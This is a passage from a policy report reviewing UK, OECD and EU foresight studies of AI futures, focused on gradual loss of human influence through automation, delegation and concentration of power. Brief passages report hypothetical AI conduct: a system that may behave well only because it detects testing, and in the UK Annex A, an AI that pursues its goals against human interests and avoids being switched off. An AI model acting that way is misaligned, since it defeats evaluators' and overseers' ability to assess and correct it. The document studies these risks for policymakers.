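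In the AI "Wild West" scenario, the problem is the volume of misuse. Many developers, some of them in authoritarian states, sell moderately capable systems, and criminals use cloned voices and faces for fraud. The main change is the weakening of shared information, as people can hardly distinguish generated material from human work and schools struggle to teach children who are confused about what a fact is. GO-Science also mentioned growing disengagement from democratic processes, which could make governments less accountable, but only as one item in a list of harms. Programmers lose jobs, though new digital businesses make up for some of the losses, and reliance on AI assistants may make people less creative. The market stays diverse, so no small group of companies gains control. The clearest case of delegation is that the authorities may need AI of their own to deal with so much crime.

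AI Disrupts the Workforce contains the fullest account of gradual change, which does not require AGI. Good training text runs short and builders cannot finish data centres fast enough, so companies make systems for particular tasks, which need less computing power. Inflation lasts longer than expected and labour stays more expensive than AI, so firms replace staff with it. Robots and driverless vehicles collect data as they work, which their makers use to improve them. By 2030, automation has cut jobs in accounting, IT, taxis and freight, and poverty has risen. The harm comes from ordinary use of the systems, which score 5 for safety because they do what their operators expect.

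Job losses drive this scenario, and GO-Science explained who does what and why the losses continue. It had some early evidence in BT's plan to replace about 10,000 jobs with AI by 2030 and IBM's pause in hiring for back-office jobs that AI could do. Some experts thought AI might break the historical pattern of new jobs replacing old ones, because software spreads between industries more easily than machinery. GO-Science therefore advised policymakers to prepare for the possibility that the number of jobs would fall permanently, which Global Trends had covered in one sentence.

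The other dynamics mostly follow from this one. Companies build AI into their decisions without effective checks for bias, and the people who own or supervise the systems grow richer. Critics complain that generated work is less original, and others worry about AI surveillance. Workers protest and strike, the kind of reaction Jedlička expected, but industrial action has little effect in heavily automated sectors. The disempowerment hypothesis predicts this loss of leverage. GO-Science listed higher tax revenue among the scenario's opportunities but did not ask whether a state with that revenue would still depend on its workers.

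In the scenario Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, people come to depend on AI because it serves them well. Companies that use it to support their staff outperform those that lay staff off, and some shorten the working week. A medical breakthrough wins over the public, and net job losses are small. As 2030 approaches, one company launches a system it calls AGI. Evaluators cannot tell whether the system is safe or behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. By then AI is so embedded that pausing its use would be difficult.

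Delegation and concentration both drive events in that scenario. Some see the company's enormous power as an obstacle to regulation, so the narrative focuses more on companies' accountability to governments than on governments' accountability to citizens. GO-Science also warned that people might lose skills they would need if someone had to switch the system off. These slow changes matter because they make a sudden catastrophe harder to stop. If the system proved safe, further job losses would be almost the only sign in the narrative that dependence was a problem.

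AI Disappoints looks like the mildest future. Progress is slow, investors move their money to fusion and quantum computing, and most jobs survive. A bust puts many start-ups out of business, which strengthens the big companies. Unsound automated decisions harm some people. But by 2030 companies are building better AI into their products again, without calling it AI because the public distrusts the name. People can hardly object to AI they don't know they are using, so it attracts less scrutiny, and online addiction and polarisation get worse. This change is gradual in the strict sense, but the scenario gives it only a few sentences.

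GO-Science left two of the slowest changes out of its scenarios and listed them among its "wildcards", outcomes it considered possible but unlikely by 2030. In one, people meet their social needs through AI companions and cooperate less with each other. In the other, AI replaces many jobs and governments rely on it so heavily that they risk becoming beholden to technology companies. GO-Science suggested that policymakers use the wildcards as shocks to test their plans. However, these two changes would happen gradually, and a government that prepared for a sudden shock might not recognise them while they were happening.

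### What 32 members of the public feared and wanted

GO-Science also wanted to know how people felt about these futures. With support from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, it commissioned the research company Thinks to hold workshops with 32 people in three locations. The participants had varied backgrounds and opinions on AI, and each attended two workshops.

At the first session, held in person, participants discussed what they already knew about AI and considered the relative importance of safety, capability, use and constraints such as regulation. They then went through the five scenarios and returned to their priorities. At the second session, held online, they reviewed the researchers' findings, picked out the most important risks and opportunities, and discussed who should act on them.

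The participants agreed that safety came first, even if that meant less capable AI. They wanted development to begin with safety and move slowly towards greater capability and wider use. But the organisers had described safety as how likely a system is to make mistakes or be misused. The systems in AI Disrupts the Workforce are safe by that description, and employment was not among the four factors. Ministers therefore cannot infer from the consensus how the group would have weighed reliable automation against jobs.

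The group's fears were broader than its ranking. Participants mentioned crime and unsafe systems, but also mass unemployment, an unfair distribution of the gains, and the loss of social connections, autonomy and skills. They saw job losses as inevitable, though they disagreed about which jobs AI should take. They worried that reliance on AI would make people lazy and that nobody would remember how to do the work if it failed. These fears touch on four of the five dynamics, but the fifth, the state's accountability, is largely missing. Participants expected government and regulators to keep AI safe and protect jobs, so they seem to have seen the state as a protector.

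Participants found the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario frightening and largely plausible, and some felt it was "already starting to happen". One participant thought terrorists could use such tools to kill more people than new medicines would save. Some participants commented favourably on AI Disrupts the Workforce, including one who had learned to use automated systems and now enjoyed work more.

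Thirty-two people cannot represent the country, and GO-Science acknowledged it would have preferred a larger and slower exercise. The scenarios were also designed to be troubling, as the organisers repeatedly told participants. But the design cannot fully explain participants' fears, because they had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any scenario.

### The argument about handing over control

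The discussion paper and Annex A contain parts of an argument about how people might give up control without anyone taking it from them. In its section on competition, the UK government's *Frontier AI* compares harm from AI to carbon emissions, because a company that builds a harmful system suffers only some of the harm and so has too little reason to prevent it. A developer that committed to strict safety standards could also fall behind its rivals, which might lead to a "race to the bottom". A company with an early lead could extend it by collecting data from its users or using its own AI to speed up research. The paper lists surveillance and an erosion of democratic norms among the possible effects of such concentrated market power. This argument is about companies that build AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues base theirs on similar pressure on companies that use it.

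In Annex A, the UK government listed eight categories of future risk. It distinguished the loss of human control, after which an autonomous model takes harmful actions, from "overreliance on AI systems, which cannot subsequently be unpicked". It later included overreliance among three proposed routes to catastrophe. On this route, people give AI more control over critical systems as it improves, until they depend irreversibly on systems they don't fully understand. On another, intense competition gives one company a technical lead, and the company exploits it until its model controls several key systems, which then fail. On the last, an AI system pursues its goals against human interests and avoids being switched off.

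The passage on overreliance resembles the disempowerment hypothesis and appeared fifteen months before the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. The experts GO-Science thanked included Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose scenario of accumulating harms Jedlička criticised along with theirs. But the passage is only two sentences long and does not explain why people would keep handing over control after they began to worry about it. It also ends in a failure that nobody can contain, whereas in the disempowerment hypothesis every system might work as intended. Annex A notes that many experts considered any existential threat from AI highly unlikely.

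The government's general definition of the danger also covered people giving AI control voluntarily. A LessWrong post, *UK government publishes frontier AI capabilities and risks*, quotes the government as saying that AI would have to "be given or gain some control" over systems such as military or financial ones before a loss of control could be catastrophic. The same passage describes this risk as hypothetical and hotly disputed. One discussion at the summit concluded that some decisions should not be given to AI at all, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023).

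The scenarios include only parts of this argument. GO-Science listed how much control AI would have over critical systems as one of its 27 uncertainties, but placed it on the safety axis, which contrasts careful with careless delegation. People could be careful at every step and still end up unable to take the decisions back. Cost pressure leads firms to replace workers in "AI Disrupts the Workforce", and dependence makes AI hard to pause in "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge". No scenario follows the process from a firm's decision to automate to a population that has lost its influence. The 2030 horizon may have been too short for one to do so.

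GO-Science also assumed that the public sector would be slow to adopt frontier AI. It estimated that public-sector use in 2030 would be low or medium-low in all five scenarios, including Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, where overall adoption is very high. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, this is partly because strong trade unions limit the replacement of staff. GO-Science based these estimates on the scenario narratives, not on a quantitative study. They may have been reasonable for 2030, but no scenario includes a government that runs most of its offices with AI, so officials could not use the scenarios to examine how such a government would treat its citizens.

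## OECD work on AI futures, from a risk survey to capability scenarios, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, while GO-Science was still writing its first AI scenarios, the OECD announced an Expert Group on AI Futures to help it anticipate how AI might develop and what effects it might have. The co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, and Michael Schönstein, a German official who then ran foresight at the labour ministry. According to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023), members came from education, robotics, defence, philosophy and other fields, and about a third were women. By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members.

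The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) listed what the group would help produce, including a report on AI and work and a "capstone report" with policy recommendations. The group's first large task was a survey.

### How the experts rated 131 items

OECD staff and members of the group compiled the survey from earlier research, events and discussions. It covered 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. Staff began surveying the group's own members in August 2023, so the results show what a panel of specialists thought governments should attend to. GO-Science asked 32 members of the public about its scenarios, but the OECD survey did not consult the public.

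Each respondent rated every item from 0 to 10 on "importance" and "actionability". Importance combined the size of a possible impact with its probability. A 6 meant an important issue that was not among the most important for governments, and a 10 meant the most important issue. Actionability meant how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve, mainly over the next ten to twenty years, if the political will existed. A risk scored 0 if governments had no meaningful way to reduce it, and 10 if joint action would almost certainly remove nearly all of it.

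The OECD then plotted the items on a four-quadrant grid. It called important items that governments could readily act on "policy opportunities", and said that important but harder ones needed "heightened attention". Less important items were "nice to haves" if they were easy to act on and "not high priority" if they were harder. The "not high priority" label replaced an earlier one, "not worth it".

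Staff also calculated the variance of each item's ratings, which measures how widely they spread around their average. If three experts rate a risk 7, 7 and 7, the average is 7 and the variance is 0. If they rate it 4, 7 and 10, the average is still 7, but the variance is (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6. A reader who saw only the averages could not tell that the experts disagreed in the second case.

In September 2023 Hamish Hobbs, of the OECD's foresight unit, used early results to sketch desirable and undesirable futures. He kept the items that ranked in the top fifth for importance and the top half for actionability. Two of the six undesirable features were gradual: the benefits of AI going to a select few, and AI concentrating power in harmful ways. Loss of paid work was not among the six. The actionability filter may work against slow changes, because a harm that comes from thousands of separate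 hiring decisions looks harder for governments to prevent than one from a single dangerous model. However, members asked the OECD to make clear that a low actionability score meant an item was difficult, not that it was a low priority.

Some of them also criticised the survey for paying little attention to speed. They argued that a society has more capacity to respond to the same total impact if the technology changes gradually. This is reasonable if that capacity stays intact, but under the disempowerment hypothesis it does not. The survey could not help decide between these views because respondents rated each item separately and did not consider how one loss might lead to another.

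Members also objected that people give higher ratings to things they already understand, such as AI safety. They thought this might explain why risks scored somewhat higher than benefits. If they were right, diffuse and unfamiliar changes probably scored too low.

### The ten priority risks of 2024

By June 2024 the OECD had revised the list to 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options. It selected the ten most important of each for *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (November 2024). The table lists the ten risks as described in *AI's potential futures*, an OECD blog post about the report. The OECD did not classify the risks as acute or gradual, so the last column is this report's own judgement.

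| Priority risk | What could happen | Acute or gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated cyber threats | Attackers with less skill find weaknesses in energy grids and other vital systems | Acute |
| Manipulation and disinformation | Fabricated content wears away trust in the media and democratic institutions | Gradual, with acute episodes |
| Competitive race dynamics | Companies and countries put speed before safety | A gradual pressure that can lead to acute harm |
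| Misaligned objectives | A system that screens job applicants repeats past discrimination, or a more autonomous one causes a catastrophe | Either |
| Excessive power concentration | A few companies gain control of key AI systems and turn it into political power | Gradual |
| Incidents and disasters in critical systems | Financial markets collapse, or the water or electricity supply fails | Acute |
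| Invasive surveillance | Facial recognition and online censorship reduce personal freedom | Gradual |
| Government incapacity to keep up | Rules fall further behind the technology | Gradual |
| Opacity and accountability issues | People cannot explain a system's decisions well enough to correct them | Gradual |
| Exacerbation of inequality | Richer countries and people get the use of AI first, and others fall behind | Gradual |

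Gradual risks therefore make up at least half the list. The OECD explained most fully how power could become concentrated. A few companies in a few countries own the computing infrastructure that advanced models need, so everyone else comes to depend on them. Some experts argued that these companies could then use their market control to gain political power, which might lead to widespread surveillance or authoritarian rule. In a June 2024 discussion summarised by the OECD, members added that whoever controls access to computing power also influences which technologies come next. This influence helps explain why the concentration would continue once it had begun.

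The OECD's account of inequality is less detailed. Richer people and countries get AI earlier, but the OECD did not explain how that first gain would lead to the next. Its list of AI's ten main benefits includes less poverty and inequality, if countries share the gains widely, and more transparent and accountable institutions. Both entries are defensible, since the outcome depends on policy, but they leave open whether governments would still have a reason to share the gains.

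The ten risks do not include loss of paid work, although it may be the gradual change that people fear most. The OECD discusses it under a policy action on preparing the workforce, which mainly recommends retraining and lifelong learning. The OECD also says policymakers should give more thought to long-term scenarios in which highly advanced AI displaces labour and fundamentally changes wages and employment. GO-Science had already advised preparing for a permanent fall in the number of jobs.

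The OECD came closest to the full hypothesis when it explained why governments need foresight. It argued that early action could head off trends "that would be difficult or impossible to modify retroactively", but did not specify which of the ten risks would become irreversible, or when.

### Where the experts disagreed

The group agreed most clearly on controlling dangerous models and limiting concentrations of power, the second of which addresses a gradual risk. Members also seemed to agree that a complete ban on advanced AI would do harm, but they disagreed about priorities. One expert wanted governments to put AI's broad effects on society ahead of narrower technical safety questions. Another accepted that governance was the final goal but thought safety work would make governments better able to regulate.

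Many people propose treaties for AI modelled on those for nuclear arms, but one expert thought the comparison did harm. The expert argued that AI becomes embedded in society and that its effects are neither physical nor perceptible, whereas everyone can see what a bomb does. Others replied that radiation is invisible too. That is correct, but a Geiger counter detects radiation within seconds, and nobody has a comparable instrument for detecting a population's loss of influence.

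Members were also divided over artificial general intelligence. Several wanted to study what governments should do if it arrived by 2027, including how people might keep control of it. Others doubted the concept was coherent, or thought big technology companies encouraged the discussion to attract funding. One member proposed studying "mediocre futures", in which a few capabilities advance dramatically and little else changes. The co-chairs suggested that the group could present policymakers with the different sides of the debate about loss of control, without trying to settle it.

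### From effects on society to the abilities of machines

The group met on 14 November 2024, the day the report came out, to discuss what to do next. Members thought their strength lay in scenarios, and they settled on two kinds (OECD, 2025). The first would explore what AI systems might be able to do, and the second, which could build on the first, would explore effects on particular sectors and groups, such as healthcare, education, children and the media. By March 2025, Schönstein had told the group that it would first examine how AI might evolve and then use the results to inform work on its effects (OECD, 2025).

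One expert had argued in November that nobody can predict a technology's effects without understanding its capabilities. Another wanted the group to explore how people and societies might change, possibly in unusual ways, as they adopted technology that already existed or was in sight. For example, bots might come to mediate many interactions between people, as other digital tools do now. That would be a clear case of gradual change, and it might need no further advances in AI. The group put the question of what AI will be capable of ahead of the question of how societies might change as they adopt it.

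The first result was a February 2026 working paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). It combines a research review, expert interviews, foresight methods such as horizon scanning, and extrapolation of past trends, using information available up to October 2025. The paper does not state the OECD's official views, though the OECD notes that it contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026.

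Much of the evidence points to further progress. On a test of well-specified digital tasks from 44 occupations, expert graders judged the best AI output equal to or better than human work 47.6 percent of the time. Developers have more than quadrupled the computing power used to train frontier models each year since 2010. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that it could keep growing at this pace until about 2030, when the supply of electricity may start to limit it. Developers have also learned to use computing power more efficiently, so the amount needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

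Other evidence suggests that progress could slow. Companies now train models to reason step by step by rewarding correct answers, which works best in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can easily check them. This skill may not carry over to problems whose answers are harder to check. It is also unclear how much AI will speed up its own development. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, programmers with AI assistants completed 26 percent more tasks. In a different trial, experienced developers were about 20 percent slower when they used AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

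### Nine indicators and four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues used the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, released in a trial version in mid-2025, to describe what AI might be able to do in 2030. AI researchers, psychologists and other experts developed the indicators, which consist of nine scales, each for a human ability. Each scale has five levels, and level 5 is roughly human performance. The scales cover several aspects of each ability, such as the type of movement, the objects, the surroundings and the time pressure for physical manipulation. In late 2024 the most advanced systems were at level 2 or 3 on all nine scales.

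The four scenarios assign these levels to the best systems of 2030.

| Ability | Late 2024 | Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
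| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The levels are coarse. In the Progress Slows scenario, five of the nine abilities improve by less than one level, so their scores stay the same. Hobbs and colleagues describe the scores as hypothetical, meant to convey roughly how capable AI would be in each future.

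Metacognition is the most useful ability to follow through the scenarios, because it affects how much supervision a system needs. A system with metacognition can evaluate its own reasoning, judge how confident it should be and pick out the information that matters.

In Progress Stalls it remains at level 2. Systems lose coherence on long tasks, so people have to give detailed instructions, supply context and review the results. In Progress Slows it reaches level 3, and systems correct enough of their own errors to do work that would take a person hours or days. People still define each task and review important decisions. In Progress Continues it reaches level 4, and systems complete many digital projects that would take a person about a month. People set the general direction and limits, and the system often works out the rest. In Progress Accelerates it reaches level 5, and systems pursue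 broad strategic goals, revise them when circumstances change and work with people where necessary.

People do less of the work at each level. Hobbs and colleagues treat this as a matter of what the systems can do without help. Delegation is a separate question, which includes whether a hospital or a ministry would withdraw its staff and whether it could bring them back later. An organisation might keep people in charge of a level 5 system because the law requires it, or let a level 3 system run without review because reviewers cost money.

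The paper also measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that AI can complete at least half the time. For software tasks, the figure for mid-2030 is 4 hours in Progress Stalls, 2 days in Progress Slows, 24 days in Progress Continues and more than a month in Progress Accelerates. The stalled figure is double the level at the time of writing. The other three depend on how fast the task length keeps doubling. It had been doubling about every seven months, and at that rate it would grow 256-fold in 56 months. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the one before, so the length grows only about 25-fold over the same period. In Progress Accelerates, each doubling is 10 percent faster than the last.

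Frontier models have already passed the figure given for the stalled scenario. METR, the research organisation whose measurements Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), although it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. AI progress could still stall before 2030, but at a higher level of ability than this scenario describes. Hobbs and colleagues mention a similar possibility, in which systems advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau.

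Each scenario also has two variants in which abilities develop unevenly, much as the member who proposed "mediocre futures" had wanted. In Forgetful AI, systems become creative and good at monitoring themselves but cannot retain anything they learn after training. In Digital-Only AI, they remain poor at physical work. The two variants of Progress Accelerates are artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

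The experts the OECD consulted mostly expected something like Progress Slows or Progress Continues, but all thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Hobbs and colleagues gave no probabilities. In 2024 the OECD had prepared an experiment in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a good forecasting record, would estimate the chances of future benefits and risks. Horowitz and Tetlock had asked the National Intelligence Council for such estimates.

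### The case for describing capabilities first

Separating the two subjects helps to identify what experts disagree about. At the November 2024 meeting, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a colleague presented the draft International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which found that experts disagree about some risks mainly because they expect AI to advance at different speeds. If this is right, two economists who seem to disagree about unemployment may in fact disagree about whether AI will reach level 3 or level 5, and it is better to establish that before discussing labour markets.

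Shared scenarios also let different ministries start from the same assumptions. An education ministry and a labour ministry could both ask what they would do if systems reached level 4 in problem solving by 2030, and compare their answers. Researchers will be able to measure in 2030 whether AI has reached that level, but they would find it much harder to test a panel's judgement that the concentration of power deserves an 8 for importance.

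But the separation is a serious drawback for studying gradual change, and Progress Stalls is the clearest example. In that scenario, every ability stays about the same between 2025 and 2030, but companies and governments go on adopting existing systems and building applications with them. In the invented county, the council could spend those five years moving benefit claims to existing software and lose its skilled clerks while the capability scores stayed flat. BT's plan to replace staff with AI also dates from 2023, before the OECD rated any system above level 3.

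The paper treats society almost entirely as an influence on technical progress. Public caution could slow the development of AI, regulation could speed it up or hold it back, and firms that gain little from AI might stop paying for it. The paper leaves AI's effects on society for later work. As a result, the scenarios cannot follow a loop in which automation puts people out of work, their protests lead to new laws, and the laws slow the next generation of systems. They also cannot follow the loop that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which such laws never pass. GO-Science also grouped its 2026 scenarios by the speed of technical progress, but it kept labour displacement as a separate uncertainty.

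Work on the effects has begun with employment. *AI's Implications for work* (2026), an OECD conference session in April, was due to introduce a database that uses the Capability Indicators to assess what AI means for different occupations, along with initial findings. Such a database could show which jobs are most exposed as AI capability levels rise. It would not answer the question about bots that mediate between people, because that depends on what people get used to. To study that, the OECD would have to ask the same people over many years how they deal with their doctors, their councils and one another, starting before their habits changed.

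## European Union trend reports and AI, 2024 to 2026

Foresight teams in EU institutions mostly write trend reports that start from the economy, politics and daily life, and treat AI as one influence among many. The OECD, by contrast, chose to describe AI's future capabilities before examining its effects on society. The broadest EU reports come from ESPAS, the network of nine EU institutions and bodies.

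### How nine institutions write one report

EU officials started ESPAS after the 2008 financial crisis so that the institutions would share an understanding of long-term problems. *Choosing Europe's future* (Noonan, 2024), a short summary for the European Parliament's research service, describes thinking together as a first step towards acting together. The members of ESPAS are the Parliament, the Commission, the Council's secretariat, the diplomatic service, the Court of Auditors, the European Investment Bank, a security studies institute, and two advisory committees that represent regions and civil society.

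ESPAS publishes a report on global trends before each five-year political cycle, much as the National Intelligence Council did before each presidential term. The fourth, *Global Trends to 2040: Choosing Europe's Future* (Noonan, Drozd and colleagues, 2024), came out in April 2024, shortly before the European elections. It covers ten trends: geopolitics, economic growth, demography, the environment, energy, equality, technology, health, how people live and work, and democracy.

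Six people wrote the final draft, with help from ten colleagues and direction from a steering group. They relied on published research, the network's annual conferences and discussions among the member institutions, which chose the ten topics together. Each chapter covers what the drafters observe today, what is uncertain up to 2040, and what this could mean for the EU. Short boxes describe early signs of change found through the network's horizon scanning. The report lists the uncertainties as open questions rather than developing them into scenarios. The last chapter puts six "strategic choices" to the incoming EU leaders, also as questions.

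### AI in work, inequality and democracy

The report has no chapter on AI, so it covers AI's effects under several headings. Noonan and colleagues cite an estimate that around 40 percent of workers worldwide, and 60 percent in advanced economies, have jobs highly exposed to AI. So far, middle-skilled workers have lost more jobs than low-skilled or high-skilled workers. Noonan and colleagues admit that estimates of future losses vary widely, and they do not explain what would cause exposed workers to lose their jobs. Their chart on technology and employment omits the most relevant possibility, significant disruption from new technologies, because it uses Commission projections from 2019 that assume none.

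An ageing population makes automation look less threatening, as it did in the American report. The EU will have 17 million fewer working-age people in 2040 than in 2023, and Noonan and colleagues expect shortages of both skilled and unskilled workers.

Noonan and colleagues are more definite about dependence on companies. They say many new technologies will be as basic to modern life as roads or power lines, but private companies or individuals will develop, own and control them. Large technology firms already influence how people communicate, spend and vote. Noonan and colleagues argue that companies increasingly shape the environment in which governments operate, when it used to be the other way round. Many of these companies are foreign. In a comparison by the consultancy McKinsey, Europe led in only two of ten key technologies, new materials and clean energy, and trailed badly in AI.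 Of the five dynamics, only this one clearly shapes part of the argument, because it leads to a strategic choice about how much economic risk and friction EU leaders would accept in exchange for technological sovereignty.

The report also describes wealth becoming more concentrated within the EU. In 2021 the richest fifth of the population received 38.2 percent of household income and the poorest fifth 7.9 percent, and wealth is more unequal than income. One of the report's boxes suggests that AI could make this worse if the richest 1 percent can buy powerful tools that others cannot afford, such as genetic enhancement or life-extending treatments, because their wealth could then give them greater abilities too.

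Noonan and colleagues report that 13 percent of respondents in the EU feel lonely most or all of the time, and they partly blame technology. They think social media "bubbles" encourage young men and women to drift apart politically. In another box, they imagine AI generating a virtual world on demand for each user, and ask what would still hold a community together. They also worry about falling school results, but link these to the pandemic, not AI.

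The most gradual change they describe is the decline of democracy. They warn that a country can slide into autocracy without any change to its constitution. Economic stagnation and inequality make people distrustful, which increases polarisation, and polarised voters become more willing to accept a strong leader who dispenses with elections. AI could amplify this process through manipulation, or counteract it by making public consultation easier. As in the American report, the danger is that citizens lose faith in the state, rather than that the state stops needing its citizens.

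Noonan and colleagues touch on that second danger without naming it. They expect indebted governments with ageing populations to look for new revenue, perhaps from taxes on digital assets or on the very rich. A government that raised much of its money this way would depend less on people who work for wages. Noonan and colleagues treat the change in revenue purely as a budget question. They say almost nothing about officials or managers delegating decisions to AI, and they give one sentence to the possibility of AI "taking over".

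### What joint drafting gains and loses

The main benefit is breadth. Noonan and colleagues point out that analysts spent the years before 2020 building expertise on wars and financial crises, but the crisis came from the health sector. Gradual change also crosses departmental boundaries. A fall in hiring might first concern the labour ministry, then affect the budget, and then an election. An institution that watched only one of these would miss the connections.

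Joint ownership may also protect the work. Tulsi Gabbard could end the American series by abolishing one team, but nobody has comparable power over all nine ESPAS members. A disclaimer states that the report binds none of them, so each can cite it without endorsing it.

The drawback of joint drafting is clearest in the strategic choices. On technology, the drafters ask how EU rules can encourage innovation and bring economic benefits while preventing harm. No institution would object to any of those aims, so the question does not help a commissioner decide anything. A harder question might be whether public authorities should keep enough trained staff to do their work without AI, even when it costs more. Leaders could then see what they had to give up. The question about sovereignty does include a trade-off, which suggests that joint drafting makes hard questions less likely but doesn't rule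 them out.

The drafters had good reason to hold back, since officials should be careful about telling newly elected leaders what to do. But they also hedge where no political choice is involved. The report says that AI may create or destroy jobs and strengthen or weaken democracy, but it seldom explains what would determine the outcome. Lack of space probably contributed as much as the need for agreement. The report covers the ten trends in about forty pages, many of them taken up by charts and photographs.

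### The ESPAS paper on AI to 2040

ESPAS's *Artificial intelligence, quantum and cybersecurity by 2040*, completed no earlier than October 2025, is narrower and more outspoken. It also covers quantum computers, which use the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers and could one day break today's encryption. The steering group ordered the paper, and experts from the Commission, the Parliament, the Court of Auditors and outside the EU institutions prepared it. They reviewed the literature, held a foresight workshop and interviewed senior specialists. They also questioned AI models run by the Commission's research centre, although the paper warns officials about relying too heavily on such systems.

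Like the 2024 report, the paper has no scenarios. It follows general trends, and its drafters concede that many of their projections apply only to the next couple of years, although its title refers to 2040.

It nevertheless contains the fullest treatment of the five dynamics in any ESPAS publication discussed here. ESPAS expects AI to become part of every area of the economy, society and government within fifteen years if current trends continue, and to need less and less direction from people. AI agents would run whole processes while employees supervised them. ESPAS saw early signs of displacement in a fall in entry-level vacancies.

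The passage on delegation describes how leaders of public bodies and companies may not understand the limits of the AI systems they use, or may trust the systems and themselves too much, and then build flawed outputs into important decisions. As AI spreads through government, elected bodies find it harder to check how officials reached a decision, and the public loses confidence. When mixed teams of people and AI agents make mistakes, it may be unclear who is responsible.

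This explains how bad decisions get through, but the disempowerment hypothesis does not depend on them. Officials would have even more reason to stop checking AI outputs if those outputs were excellent. ESPAS comes closer to that problem when it warns that people gradually lose skills they no longer use. An official who has never decided a case without AI will struggle to judge whether the AI decided it well.

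ESPAS also rejects the popular expectation that machines will do the work while people live on a universal income and turn to creative pursuits. It argues that AI will sooner or later take over creative activities too, if it can automate them, and that people need work, or something else of value to others, for a sense of competence and purpose. The argument about creative activities is weaker than it looks, because people still play chess although computers play it better. The argument about purpose is stronger, but it concerns wellbeing more than power. People on a universal income might have plenty of purpose but no way to put pressure on the government that pays it.

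ESPAS expects that if AI replaces workers instead of making them more productive, the social divide will deepen and wealth will flow to those who control the technology. It thinks this could reduce people's participation in civic life and put democracy itself at risk. Like Kulveit and colleagues, it therefore connects paid work and wealth to political accountability. However, ESPAS attributes the political harm to an unfair distribution of the gains, and does not consider that a government might have less reason to listen to people whose labour it no longer needs. On its account, generous redistribution would solve most of the problem.

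Concentration of power gets the most space, mainly as a contest between states. In 2025 the United States and China held close to 95 percent of the commercially available computing capacity for AI, and the United States alone held 85 percent. ESPAS warns that whoever controls the models, chips and data centres can concentrate power "on an unprecedented scale".

Most of the recommendations therefore concern catching up. ESPAS wants a deeper European market for risk capital, faster construction of data centres, an early switch to encryption that quantum computers cannot break, and perhaps a joint AI laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN. It also suggests that Europe could build smaller, more efficient general-purpose models based on open-source software.

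A few recommendations address gradual change directly:

- The EU should consider requiring designers to make AI tools that encourage critical thinking and keep a person "in the driving seat", partly to prevent a decline in skills.
- Public bodies and companies should revise how they make decisions and assess risks as AI agents join their workforce.
- Psychologists, doctors and sociologists should study how AI changes people and society.
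- Regulators should act early, since rules that arrive late may be unable to undo the effects of general-purpose AI.

ESPAS's proposals for tools that make users stop and think are hard to reconcile with the rest of its report. ESPAS warns that European firms that adopt AI slowly will fall behind their competitors, and it wants them to move faster. The disempowerment hypothesis rests on this same competitive pressure. A tool that makes its users stop and think will usually be slower than one that doesn't, and ESPAS does not explain why a firm under that pressure would choose it. A legal requirement could solve this within Europe, but firms elsewhere could still choose the faster tool.

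### The Commission's Strategic Foresight Report of 2025

The Commission, the EU's executive, has published its own Strategic Foresight Reports since 2020. It presented the 2025 edition, *Resilience 2.0*, in Strasbourg on 9 September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission aims to be proactive and anticipate crises* (2025). The European Commission (2025) called this edition "a transitional one" and promised to use the full range of foresight methods from 2026.

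The report discusses social cohesion mainly in connection with algorithms. CursDeGuvernare's *Reziliența 2.0*, a Romanian press summary, reports that the Commission sees democracy and fundamental values eroding. According to the summary, the Commission thinks that disinformation, along with polarisation aggravated by social networks and their algorithms, is speeding up this erosion and damaging cohesion and trust. But the Commission also found that trust in the EU itself had risen, especially among the young. It listed social isolation and poor mental health, especially among the young, as strains on welfare and health systems.

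On AI, the Commission wants the EU to lead in the ethical governance of new technologies and to help labour markets adapt to digital change. It recommends joint public purchasing to reduce dependence on other countries, particularly in cloud computing, where large American companies control most of the infrastructure. The Commission thus treats AI mainly as a matter of competitiveness and governance, and blames social media for the harm to cohesion. That division may soon seem outdated if people get more of their news and companionship from chatbots.

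The EU's formal discussion of such reports is slow. The European Economic and Social Committee's opinion, *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal in July 2026, ten months after the Commission presented its report. The fuller method was due to begin that same year.

### A workshop on science in 2035

The Scientific Advice Mechanism, which gives the Commission independent scientific advice, ran a much narrower exercise in Brussels on 26 and 27 October 2023. Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, had asked how the EU could make good use of AI in science. *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024), published by SAPEA, a consortium of European academy networks, describes how 27 participants imagined research in 2035. SAPEA chose them mostly from its member academies' nominations. They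 came from 13 countries and included physicists, an art historian, a defence specialist and professional futurists. Nobody could attribute remarks to named participants afterwards.

The School of International Futures, a non-profit organisation, designed the two days:

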